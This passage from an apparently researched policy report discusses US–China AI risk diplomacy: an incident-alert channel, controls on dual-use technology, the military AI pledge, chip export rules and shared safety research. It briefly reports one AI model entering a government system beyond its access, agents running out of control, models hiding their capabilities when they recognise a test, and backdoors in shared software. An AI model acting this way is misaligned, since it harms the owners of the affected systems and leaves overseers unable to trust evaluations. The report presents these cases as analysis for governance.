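In the example this is 9 + 0 + 2 hours, with transmission taking seconds. The zero assumes that the company reports immediately, which is optimistic. If the company took the full 72 hours New York allows, the alert would go out at hour 83, and if it took California's ordinary 15 days, the channel would be pointless. Company lawyers would also have a reason to wait, because anything a company tells Washington about an accident might later become evidence against it. California sued OpenAI in November over a similar accident, the Hugging Face attack. A low threshold for the channel would therefore be of little use without a fast domestic reporting duty and some protection for companies that report.

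The most sensitive field is the method of entry. Describing an unrepaired flaw would help Chinese engineers close it, but also help Chinese hackers use it against American companies. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to tell a government ministry about flaws in their products within two days, and American officials suspect that the security services receive these reports. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use. The form should let the sender withhold the method until a repair exists, since the recipient can block the addresses without it.

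A case from June 2026 shows how a threshold based on harm fails. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise, EconoTimes reported. The company found no evidence that individual records had been accessed. If the service had been Chinese, a high threshold based on harm would have produced no alert, even though Beijing would have wanted to know why American software was inside a government system.

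Two levels would probably work better. The technical desks would exchange routine notices under the low threshold, perhaps in one daily batch, without waking anyone. An urgent alert would go out when an incident reached a government, military or critical system in the other country, or when agents were still running outside anyone's control. In the example, the second condition was met at hour 9, so the urgent alert would still have gone out at hour 11.

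### Smaller steps around the channel

The best US–China example of a confidence-building measure is the two militaries' work on maritime safety. They have held talks under a 1998 agreement, and since 2014 they have had written rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. Beijing cancelled the talks in August 2022, and they resumed in 2024. The two sides met again in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 and reviewed how each had applied the encounter rules over the year, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). The report gives no results, and regular meetings do not prove that pilots fly more safely, though officers who meet every year at least know whom to call.

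A step can also be a single act, such as giving notice of a test. In September 2024, China told the United States that it was about to test a long-range missile over the Pacific, and the Pentagon welcomed the notice. An AI version would be a notice sent before a company runs a large test with agents that can attack computers. It would list the dates, the servers the company will use and a telephone number. Chinese engineers who saw traffic from those servers would know what it was. Companies would dislike revealing their schedules, and a hostile agency could hide a real attack inside an announced test, so the notice should cover only tests with some risk of reaching outside networks.

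Other steps need even less trust. Before settling the threshold, the two governments could exchange contact lists, agree on Chinese and English translations for terms such as "loss of control", and send a test message every day. If the test messages stopped, that would be an early sign of political trouble.

### Objections

Sceptics can point to 2001, 2022 and 2023 as evidence that China doesn't answer when it matters. This is a good reason not to rely on the channel in a confrontation over Taiwan. It is less convincing for accidents, where the sender wants to explain what happened and the recipient wants to hear it. A written alert also arrives even if nobody answers the phone. Negotiators could make a suspension less likely by keeping the channel out of the military talks that Beijing tends to cancel, and by stating that it stays open when other contacts stop. Neither step would stop a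 government determined to suspend the channel in protest. The current link to the trade talks is a weakness because those talks could be cancelled too.

Deception is a more serious problem. President Carter used the hotline in December 1979 to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, which Carter regarded as false. An attacker could likewise falsely blame an escaped model. Even a partly true claim of accident may achieve little. When a Chinese balloon entered US airspace in 2023, Beijing expressed regret and called it a civilian airship blown off course, but Washington shot it down anyway. Biden later said that Xi had not known where the balloon was.

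An alert can be informative even when the sender may be lying. Suppose Chinese officials think an intrusion is 80% likely to be an accident and 20% likely to be an attack. They expect an alert after 90% of accidents and a false alert after 30% of attacks. If an alert arrives, the chance that the intrusion was an accident rises to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.06), or about 92%. If no alert arrives, it falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.14), or about 36%.

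A channel therefore makes silence suspicious. If the American government sends no message because it hasn't heard from its own company, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attacker, whereas without a channel they would have read nothing into the silence. This is probably the strongest argument for fast company reporting. It is also why either side should be able to send a query ("Is this yours?") as well as an alert. Lies are easier to tolerate if the form focuses on facts that the recipient can check, such as whether the traffic stopped when the sender said it did.

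Chinese officials have long objected that crisis lines are like seat belts for speeding drivers, and that the United States wants them so that it can keep flying close to China's coast at less risk. An AI channel could have the same effect if companies or governments ran more dangerous tests because they expected an alert to prevent escalation. If the channel made each incident 30% less likely to escalate, a rise of about 43% in the number of incidents would cancel the benefit (0.7 × 1.43 ≈ 1). An increase that large seems unlikely, since a company's testing schedule hardly depends on a diplomatic channel, but nobody has measured the channel's effect on the number of incidents.

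The channel could also become an excuse for doing nothing else. In a pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries were useful across a wider range of scenarios than almost any other capability. But mobilising institutions could stop a crisis in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for restricting the deployment of AI systems. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, so the exact figures mean little, but the pattern is plausible. In the Shanghai example, the alert helped Chinese officials interpret what was happening, but the agents stopped because the developer could shut them down.

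## Judging controls on technology with civilian and military uses

Controls on technology are meant to work before something goes wrong, by limiting who can have a dangerous capability or how they may use it, whereas an incident channel helps only afterward. Two rivals can negotiate a limit, or one government can impose it alone, as the United States has done with AI chips since 2022. Negotiated limits are harder when the technology is dual-use, because neither government wants to give up the civilian benefits or let the other disguise weapons as civilian technology.

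### What makes a dual-use technology controllable

Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, yet states have limited many weapons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) uses two properties, distinguishability and integration, to explain why some technologies are easier to limit than others.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It is high when the military version looks different, comes from different production lines, operates from different places, and takes a long time to build from the civilian version. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carries. By contrast, a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs.

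Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology, and it depends partly on how cheap the technology is. Nuclear technology has low integration because it has a few important uses at isolated sites, so an inspector at a uranium plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Drones have high integration, so an inspector looking for armed models at a drone factory might also learn about batteries, sensors and the country's capacity to produce other military drones.

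States need more inspection to detect cheating when distinguishability is low, and each inspection reveals more sensitive information when integration is high. States can often work around one of these problems. When they face both, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone, more inspection solves the first problem but worsens the second.

They tested the theory on 24 technologies, which they divided into 29 cases because some technologies changed over time. The table adds up their results:

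| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range rockets after 1970: agreements in 2 of 2 cases | Warships, aircraft, artillery: 16 of 16 |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear and chemical technology: 3 of 6 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites after 1970: 1 of 5 |

Long-range rockets show how a technology can become easier to control. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to freeze their missile numbers. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the United States demanded inspections, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American analysts could tell them apart, and the two governments limited missiles without on-site inspections.

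Satellites changed in the opposite direction. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to include the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused and had no good way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Three rounds of talks failed, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a complete ban was impossible to verify and that inspections would reveal too much.

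The results suggest that distinguishability matters more than integration. States reached some kind of agreement in all 18 cases where the uses were easy to tell apart, but in only four of the 11 where they weren't. Agreements were more common for widely used technologies (17 of 21) than for niche ones (five of eight). These counts call for caution because Vaynman and Volpe classified both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, and because three of the agreements were terms that victors imposed on defeated countries. The one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a huge scale.

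### Chips, weights, decision software and autonomous weapons

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. But their data leave out components such as microprocessors, and technologies that support weapons but aren't weapons themselves. They think most of these would also belong in the dead zone, but add that states have had little to gain from limiting them. States may have more to gain from limiting AI chips, so applying the theory to chips and software is an extrapolation.

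**Chips** have very low distinguishability, because switching one from civilian to military use only requires running a different program. They also have very high integration, so a ban on military use of AI chips would be in the dead zone. Limits on the number of chips or the size of any training run, such as compute thresholds, avoid part of the problem because they cover every user and nobody has to tell the uses apart. However, they also restrict civilian work.

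**Model weights**, the numbers that make up a trained model, are even harder to control. A hospital and a missile unit could hold identical copies, and further training can quickly adapt a copy to a new purpose. Satellites and customs officers would also find little evidence of copying. Unlike a reactor inspection, full access to the weights would give an inspector the technology being inspected. Governments have better prospects of protecting their own countries' weights from theft, which is in their interest anyway.

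**Military decision software** helps officers choose targets, plan operations or interpret warnings. Much of it could be a commercial model connected to classified data, so outsiders would struggle to tell what it is for, and inspecting it could expose war plans. States seem very unlikely to allow inspection of a nuclear launch system, although the theory suggests they might, because the system does one job and is isolated from the rest of the military. Integration measures how much an inspection reveals about other capabilities, but some systems are too sensitive to show a rival even if they reveal nothing else.

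**Autonomous weapons** are easier to tell apart from civilian technology when they are large. Vaynman and Volpe class drones before 2006 as easy to distinguish, but place later ones in the dead zone, after cheap commercial models spread. An uncrewed warship is still easy to recognise. But a rule on autonomy has to separate weapons that a human controls from weapons that choose their own targets, and the two can look identical. Satellites could help check a limit on the number of large uncrewed ships, but they can't show whether a human decides when those ships fire.

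For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead of possession. Other states can then watch what a government does without inspecting what it owns, but they find out about a violation only after the damage is done.

### Checking the November pledge on military AI

The pledge that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit is a limit on behaviour. As AsiaOne quoted him, its broad version requires humans to be "involved" in any military decision that AI makes, and its narrow version only in the launch of a "major military operation". Neither version defines "involved" or "major", and they give different answers in ordinary cases:

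| Case | Any military decision | Launch of a major operation | What an outsider could see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A ship's gun fires automatically at an incoming missile | Breach | No breach | The shots and their speed |
| A commander launches drones that then choose their own targets | Breach | No breach | The launch and the strikes |
| Software proposes 600 targets and an officer approves each one | Depends on "involved" | Depends on "involved" | The strikes |
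| Software fires missiles under an order signed a month earlier | Depends on "involved" | Depends on "involved" | The launch |
| An AI agent attacks a power grid without an order | Breach | Breach, if cyberattacks count | The power cut, perhaps the code |

The first case is already normal. Navies have had guns with an automatic mode for decades, because a missile can arrive before an officer has time to decide. The broad version, taken literally, would ban these guns, so governments probably mean something closer to the narrow version.

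In the third case, a researcher can at least calculate how much attention each decision gets:

review time = officers × hours worked ÷ decisions

One officer who approves 600 targets in ten hours has an average of one minute for each, while five officers dividing the same targets would have five minutes for each. A treaty could set a minimum time per target, but outsiders see only the strikes, so they would need the military's own records to check compliance.

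Response speed is one of the few visible clues to whether a machine made the decision to fire. If a missile battery fires back within two seconds, a machine almost certainly decided. If it fires after ten minutes, an observer learns very little, because software can be programmed to wait. Drones that keep attacking after jamming has cut their radio link are probably choosing targets themselves, but a human may still have launched them, which satisfies the narrow version.

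The two governments may also disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. At UN talks in 2018, China said that the weapons it considered unacceptable combined several features, including being impossible to stop once started. A weapon that its operators could shut down would fall outside that definition.

It would be more useful to check narrower rules whose breach the other side can see. Four seem possible:

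1. Each military publishes its rules on who must approve an attack. Outsiders can compare the texts and notice changes, but not whether units follow them.
2. Uncrewed ships and aircraft keep an agreed distance from crewed ones. Radar on the crewed ship can record a violation.
3. A human operator answers by radio within, say, two minutes when a foreign ship calls an uncrewed one. Either side can test this at any time, though a reply shows only that someone is available.
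4. Each military keeps a log of who authorised each attack by an uncrewed system and regularly sends the other side hashes of the entries. After an accident it reveals the relevant entry, and the other side checks it against the hash.

The hashes in the fourth rule wouldn't show that an entry was true when it was written, and a government could refuse to reveal the entry. The other side could also infer how busy a force was from the number of hashes, so each side should send a fixed number, using dummy entries to make up any shortfall.

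The pledge has some value even without these rules. Few leaders want software to start a war, so both countries have their own reasons to keep the narrow version. They are much more tempted to break the broad version in air defence, cyber operations and fast targeting, where waiting for a person to decide could lose the engagement. Competition over AI will probably affect the agreement in these areas, although Bessent said it would not.

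### US chip controls in December 2026

Export controls avoid one difficulty of arms control, because a government can impose them without its rival's consent. The first strategic aim of the American controls, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, was to choke off China's access to the future of AI by restricting advanced chips. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

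The present ceiling for sales to China dates from January 2026. Until then, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security normally refused licences for chips as advanced as Nvidia's H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips below two limits. One is on memory speed. The other is on total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation:

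H200: about 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

The limit is 21,000, so the H200 qualifies but Nvidia's newer B200, at roughly 36,000, does not. The exporter must also show that American customers won't have to wait for their orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States.

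Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in other countries. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how the Chinese company iFlytek used restricted Nvidia chips this way through third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls such remote access a "path of least resistance" around the chip controls. It was unclear whether the Commerce Department had the power to stop these rentals. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department that power, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

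The department acted under its existing powers on 16 November. Its new rule, which took effect three days later, controls the chips that go into a data centre and not the rental itself. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries.
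- Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
- Data centres that already provided this much computing must obtain a licence within 90 days, by about 17 February 2027.
- Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences for advanced chips, with an exception for qualifying American-owned companies.
- Chip factories abroad have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is not a controlled data-centre chip.

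Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s. At the speed and efficiency assumed earlier for the H100, that many chips would take 38 days to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP and more than ten years to complete one of 10^26. The rule therefore covers clusters much smaller than those that train the largest models.

The same rule formally removed a control on model weights. The Biden administration had introduced this control for closed models in January 2025, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) reported. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the wider rule containing the control.

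The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen with a rule from the bureau. Bessent's Treasury also leads the talks with China, so the same officials could now bargain over the rule in those talks. The rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027, and its details may change.

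The H200 licence now matters much less in practice. On 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling the chip in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Washington still allowed the sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Comparable chips from other companies, such as AMD's MI325X, can still qualify.

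### China's controls and its own chips

China also restricts trade in both directions. It has required export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, since 2023, and for several rare earths since April 2025. It also limits imports of American chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that China was approving H200 deliveries case by case in August 2026. ByteDance and Tencent each had an American allowance thought to be up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland. The November rule now extends a licence requirement to large overseas sites that serve such companies.

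Few H200s reached China even while Washington allowed the sales. In July a senior Commerce official told Congress that exports had been minimal, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In November Bessent still described a "paucity of orders" and attributed it to China's effort to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. He has an interest in saying China's chips lag, but his account of the orders fits James's report that domestic chips were taking over the Chinese market.

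### Five questions about a control

A researcher can judge any of these controls by asking:

1. What is its stated aim, and does achieving it reduce a danger to both countries?
2. Whom does it affect, including people it was not aimed at?
3. How could the targets evade it?
4. What could they use instead?
5. How does it affect the rival's willingness to talk?

The November rule, for example, is meant to hinder companies from "countries of concern" in training advanced models, according to its text as quoted in Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. That aim concerns relative power. Achieving it reduces risk only if slower Chinese training makes accidents, misuse or escalation less likely, which needs a separate argument. Practice can also differ from the stated aim. Under the January rule, officials were supposed to review each H200 licence on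 its merits, but The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the head of the bureau had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

The rule mainly affects large Chinese companies and the data centres in Southeast Asia and elsewhere that serve them. A Chinese safety group that rents 64 chips is far below the threshold. But it could lose access if its data centre also serves bigger Chinese customers, because the threshold applies to their combined use.

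The simplest evasion would be for a company to rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected data centres. If it then used the data centres together for one training run, they might count as linked, but someone would have to detect this. A company could also use a local firm to conceal its parent, or smuggle the chips. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

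Earlier controls had similar weaknesses. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the first rules relied too heavily on the speed of the connections between chips, which manufacturers could understate or make adjustable after sale. Developers could also make up for weaker chips by using more of them. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a Chinese-made processor much more advanced than the controls were meant to let Chinese factories produce.

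Evasion and substitution together determine how much time a control buys. If the compute needed for a given ability shrinks by a constant factor each year, then roughly:

delay in years = log(compute wanted ÷ compute available) ÷ log(yearly shrinkage)

Suppose a Chinese developer wants 100,000 H100-equivalents. The control stops it from buying them, but it rents 10,000 abroad and buys Chinese chips equivalent to another 15,000, which gives it a quarter of what it wanted. At the shrinkage rates that Barnett reports, 3 to 60 times a year, the delay is 4 to 15 months. If Chinese factories later supply 50,000 instead of 15,000, the delay falls to between six weeks and six months. A growing stock of chips would shorten it further.

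The effect on talks is harder to measure, but a researcher can begin by comparing dates:

| US control | Chinese response | Next meeting of the presidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022: first broad chip controls | Complaint to the World Trade Organization | November 2022, Bali |
| October 2023: tighter chip limits | New licences for graphite exports | November 2023, Woodside |
| December 2024: 140 more companies and institutions listed | Ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US | October 2025, Busan |
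| September 2025: controls extended to affiliates of listed companies | Much wider rare-earth controls | October 2025, Busan |

In each case China answered with a trade measure or a legal complaint. The November 2026 rule took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and they still discussed AI. When Beijing suspended arms-control talks in July 2024, it cited American arms sales to Taiwan. Chip controls therefore seem to provoke retaliation without usually ending official contact. The sample is small, though, and summits are harder to cancel than meetings between technical staff. These cases also can't show whether the controls make Chinese officials say less in meetings.

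### Whether controls help or hinder risk reduction

Supporters argue that controls buy time and bargaining power. The best evidence that they slow Chinese developers is a 2024 interview in which Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise expects sales of H200 chips to improve China's ability to build frontier models. But a delay reduces risk only if someone uses it, for example to test models or negotiate. If the leading country spends a 12-month delay building more powerful models with no extra safety work, both countries may end up no safer.

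Both governments have already used controls as bargaining chips. After they met in Busan in 2025, Washington suspended its rule on affiliates for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025), and Beijing suspended its wider rare-earth controls. Neither concession concerned AI safety. Supporters of controls can point out that Washington had something to offer, but critics can answer that each side gave up a measure it had introduced only weeks earlier, leaving both roughly where they started.

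Critics also argue that controls feed mistrust and stop the two sides from using the same hardware, which both could monitor. A chip registry works best when most chips pass through a few suppliers outside China. If Chinese data centres switch to Chinese-made chips, foreign supply records will show much less about those centres. A later limit on training runs would then be harder to verify, so a control that slows Chinese developers today could weaken an agreement in 2030.

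That argument is plausible, but American chips are useful for monitoring only if Beijing accepts it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had proposed that exported chips report their location. Beijing also wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022. The controls probably gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy local chips, but nobody can say how much of the shift they caused.

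Washington relaxed a major control on H200 chips in January, but China bought few of them, so removing controls would probably not bring back shared hardware by itself. If Beijing doesn't much want H200s, offering more of them also gives American negotiators little to trade. Newer chips could be different, and Washington could test this by offering a limited number of B200s for data centres that accept location checks and declare their large training runs. If Beijing refused, the case for shared hardware would be much weaker, but acceptance would give supporters their first example of a chip control that led to some verification. The Trump administration shows no sign of making such an offer.

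## Deciding which safety research the two countries can share

Although chip controls are meant to keep technology from a rival, a government may want its rival to have some safety technology if an accident on the other side could hurt both. In the early 1960s, the United States had to decide whether to share permissive action links (PALs), locks that stop anyone without the code from detonating a nuclear weapon. American engineers had begun fitting them to weapons in Europe. Officials in Washington wanted Soviet weapons to have locks too, since one Soviet officer acting alone could have destroyed an American city.

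The United States explained permissive action links (PALs), the locks on its nuclear weapons, in outline and kept the detailed engineering secret. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, spoke about them publicly in December 1962, and Bucknall and colleagues write that Washington also shared basic designs with Moscow. They say this was possible because both sides clearly gained from preventing accidental escalation, and because early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

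Later locks on nuclear weapons were harder to share. Engineers buried them deep inside the weapon and designed them to disable the weapon after several wrong codes, so fully explaining the lock would also have revealed much about the weapon. According to a 2007 New York Times report, the Clinton administration decided not to give China the technology in the early 1990s because it feared teaching Beijing too much about American weapons.

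Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises him as arguing that the outcome depends on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other. A government can explain a simple idea in a speech, but sharing a complex system requires engineers from both countries to work together, which risks exposing each side's secrets. Ding therefore sees contact between scientists as a way both to pass on know-how that nobody can write down and to build the trust that makes officials willing to share it.

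American and Russian weapons laboratories began exchanging visits in 1992 and went on to work together on the safety of warheads and nuclear material. A similar programme with Chinese laboratories started a few years later but collapsed around 1999, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapon designs. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory for most of the 1990s, describes China as a latecomer to nuclear science and safety and "eager to learn", so the programme doesn't seem to have collapsed because China was unwilling to take part.

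Ding's explanation is plausible, but a handful of cases can't settle whether it is right. Washington had a much stronger motive in Russia, where a collapsing state had lost track of some of its nuclear material, and it paid for much of the work. Close contact between scientists may also have been as much a result of good relations as a cause of them. The US and Chinese governments opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, reports the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit (NTI, 2026). Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. If officials return to the subject and make quick progress, that would be some evidence for Ding's explanation.

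Some AI safety ideas resemble the early PAL. For example, a developer can describe in a few pages how to have one model monitor another's actions and stop it when something looks wrong. Searching a particular model for hidden goals is more like the later locks, because researchers need access to the model itself.

### Four ways cooperation can go wrong

Bucknall and colleagues offer a way to sort such projects. They first distinguish coordination, in which two parties pursue an agreed goal independently, from collaboration, in which the parties do the work together. They then ask four questions about a proposed project.

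1. Could it advance dangerous capabilities everywhere? Training models on people's ratings of their answers made them safer, but it also made them more useful.
2. Could it help the rival more than oneself? Testers learn how to get the best performance out of a model, and a developer who is behind may gain more from those tricks than one who is ahead.
3. Could it expose other secrets? A joint study of how AI might attack a country's networks needs detailed knowledge of those networks.
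4. Could it give a partner the chance to do harm? Someone could hide a backdoor, a secret way in, in software that both sides use.

They apply these questions to four areas of research:

| Area | Advances capabilities | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Chance to do harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
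| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification is a good candidate for sharing because it mostly confirms existing claims. A method for proving how much compute a training run used doesn't make the model better, and the two sides can agree in advance which facts they will check. Under the 1992 Open Skies Treaty, for example, members could fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Joint development also has a benefit that the other areas mostly lack, since neither government is likely to trust a tool that the other built alone. The main danger is that a partner builds in a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues would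 manage this risk by developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Protocols are written procedures, such as a definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights. They score best because they record what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's systems. The remaining risk is political, since governments and companies have long used international standards to favour their own products.

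Infrastructure includes shared software and computers. A computer cluster built for safety research can also train a weapon system, and connecting it to national facilities may reveal how those facilities work. Evaluations measure what a model can do. Those that cover weapons or hacking come close to revealing secrets, and a good test of a dangerous ability lets anyone trying to build that ability measure their progress.

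These ratings are the judgment of 22 people and cover only risks. Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits to later research. That omission matters most for protocols, which are low-risk almost by definition. A critic could reply that a project confined to common knowledge is safe because it achieves nothing. The verification rating covers developing the tools, and gives little indication of what inspectors might learn by using them for years, which was Daley's worry.

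Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, the problem is that too few companies use those methods, and a shared protocol might help as a written standard even though it contains nothing new.

The Singapore document has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. It calls safety research an "area of mutual interest", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. The first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), defined areas of mutual interest as research and information that developers would find it in their own interest to share widely. Both editions cite the Bucknall paper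 for this idea, and four of that paper's authors, including Bengio, also worked on the 2026 edition. The document is useful evidence that engineers from rival companies will put their names to the claim, but it isn't independent of the Bucknall paper, and people who doubt the value of cooperation seldom help write a consensus on it.

### What the two countries' documents have in common

Researchers can also find topics by comparing what each country already says at home. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Researchers fluent in both languages read each document line by line in the original and marked 430 passages. They labelled each passage by the risk or governance approach it discussed, using a list adapted from Georgetown's Center for Security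 and Emerging Technology. Two authors then independently graded the overlap on each topic and discussed their disagreements. "Strong" meant that nearly all the material agreed, "moderate" that there were also important differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

| Overlap | Risks | Governance approaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting outside groups |
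| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

Seven of the eight risks show at least moderate overlap, which is encouraging. However, the risks with strong overlap are also the least controversial, since no government wants unreliable AI.

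Siddiqui and colleagues assign each topic to a forum. They propose that the two governments discuss tests for capabilities that matter to national security and how to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. Standards bodies would handle reliability and robustness in commercial products. An industry group that labels AI-generated media could admit Chinese companies, and Track 2 meetings could compare experience with compute thresholds and model registration.

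Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge several reasons why agreement between documents may not mean agreement between governments. One is that only 82 of the 241 Chinese passages, about a third, came from the Communist Party or the state. Companies produced 115, and the other 44 came from sources such as draft laws by legal scholars. On the American side, 85% of the passages came from the executive branch, but many of those were from a single order by President Biden, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The team collected its documents in April 2024, so part of the American policy it compares with China's is no longer in force.

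Both countries' documents also mention chemical and biological dangers, but the same words can describe different things. Under the Biden order, the question was how much an AI system would add to what a would-be attacker could already do. A Chinese state think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, tested for hazardous chemicals under "content security", the heading it also used for gambling and pornography. A Chinese standards committee mentioned AI-made biological and chemical weapons in one 2024 draft but dropped them from a later one. The same committee's national framework of September 2025 lists loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks of AI, so the two countries' positions have probably moved closer since then.

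The two countries may share a priority and still have no basis for working on it together. Both want to stop the theft of model weights, but each may see the other as the likely thief. A government can also require watermarks at home without taking a position on whether to design them with a rival. The study deliberately left out international declarations to see what each country tells its own public. It is therefore a good guide to which subjects officials will recognise in talks, but a poor guide to what they would sign.

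### A test report compared with a joint test

Testing is the area where officials have come closest to a promise, with the exchange of best practices that Bessent expects. There are at least four ways to cooperate on it, and they differ in how much trust they need:

| Arrangement | What each side does | What it has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common format | Tests its own models and reports the results in the same terms | That the other's report is honest |
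| Parallel testing | Runs the same test on the same public model and compares scores | Very little, because it can repeat the test |
| Mutual recognition | Accepts the other's results without repeating the test | The other's laboratories |
| Joint testing | Sends staff to test one side's model together | The other's staff, with access to the model |

Allies have already tested AI models together. The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, and an international network of such institutes, which did not include China, ran a pilot using testing software from Britain and Singapore. The usual model for mutual recognition is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's system for chemicals, whose members accept each other's safety tests if the laboratory followed agreed methods and its own government inspects it. No similar system exists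 for AI, and the United States and China would first need to agree on what a test measures.

A common format for reporting test results starts with the number of attempts allowed. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 30% of the time. It scores 30% if the tester allows one attempt, but about 97% (1 − 0.7^10) if the tester allows ten independent attempts and counts any correct answer. An American report of 97% and a Chinese report of 30% could therefore describe the same model. Without the number of attempts, officials in either capital might conclude that the other country was far ahead or far behind. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and a one-page form that records the number of attempts can prevent this one.

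The form would need perhaps ten fields: the model and version, the test and version, the number of questions, the attempts allowed, the tools the model could use, whether its safeguards were on, how hard the testers tried to get its best performance, the score with its margin of error, who ran the test, and whether they checked for signs that the model recognised it was being tested. The last field matters because some models can now recognise a test and hide what they can do. Bengio and colleagues rank this problem among their priorities.

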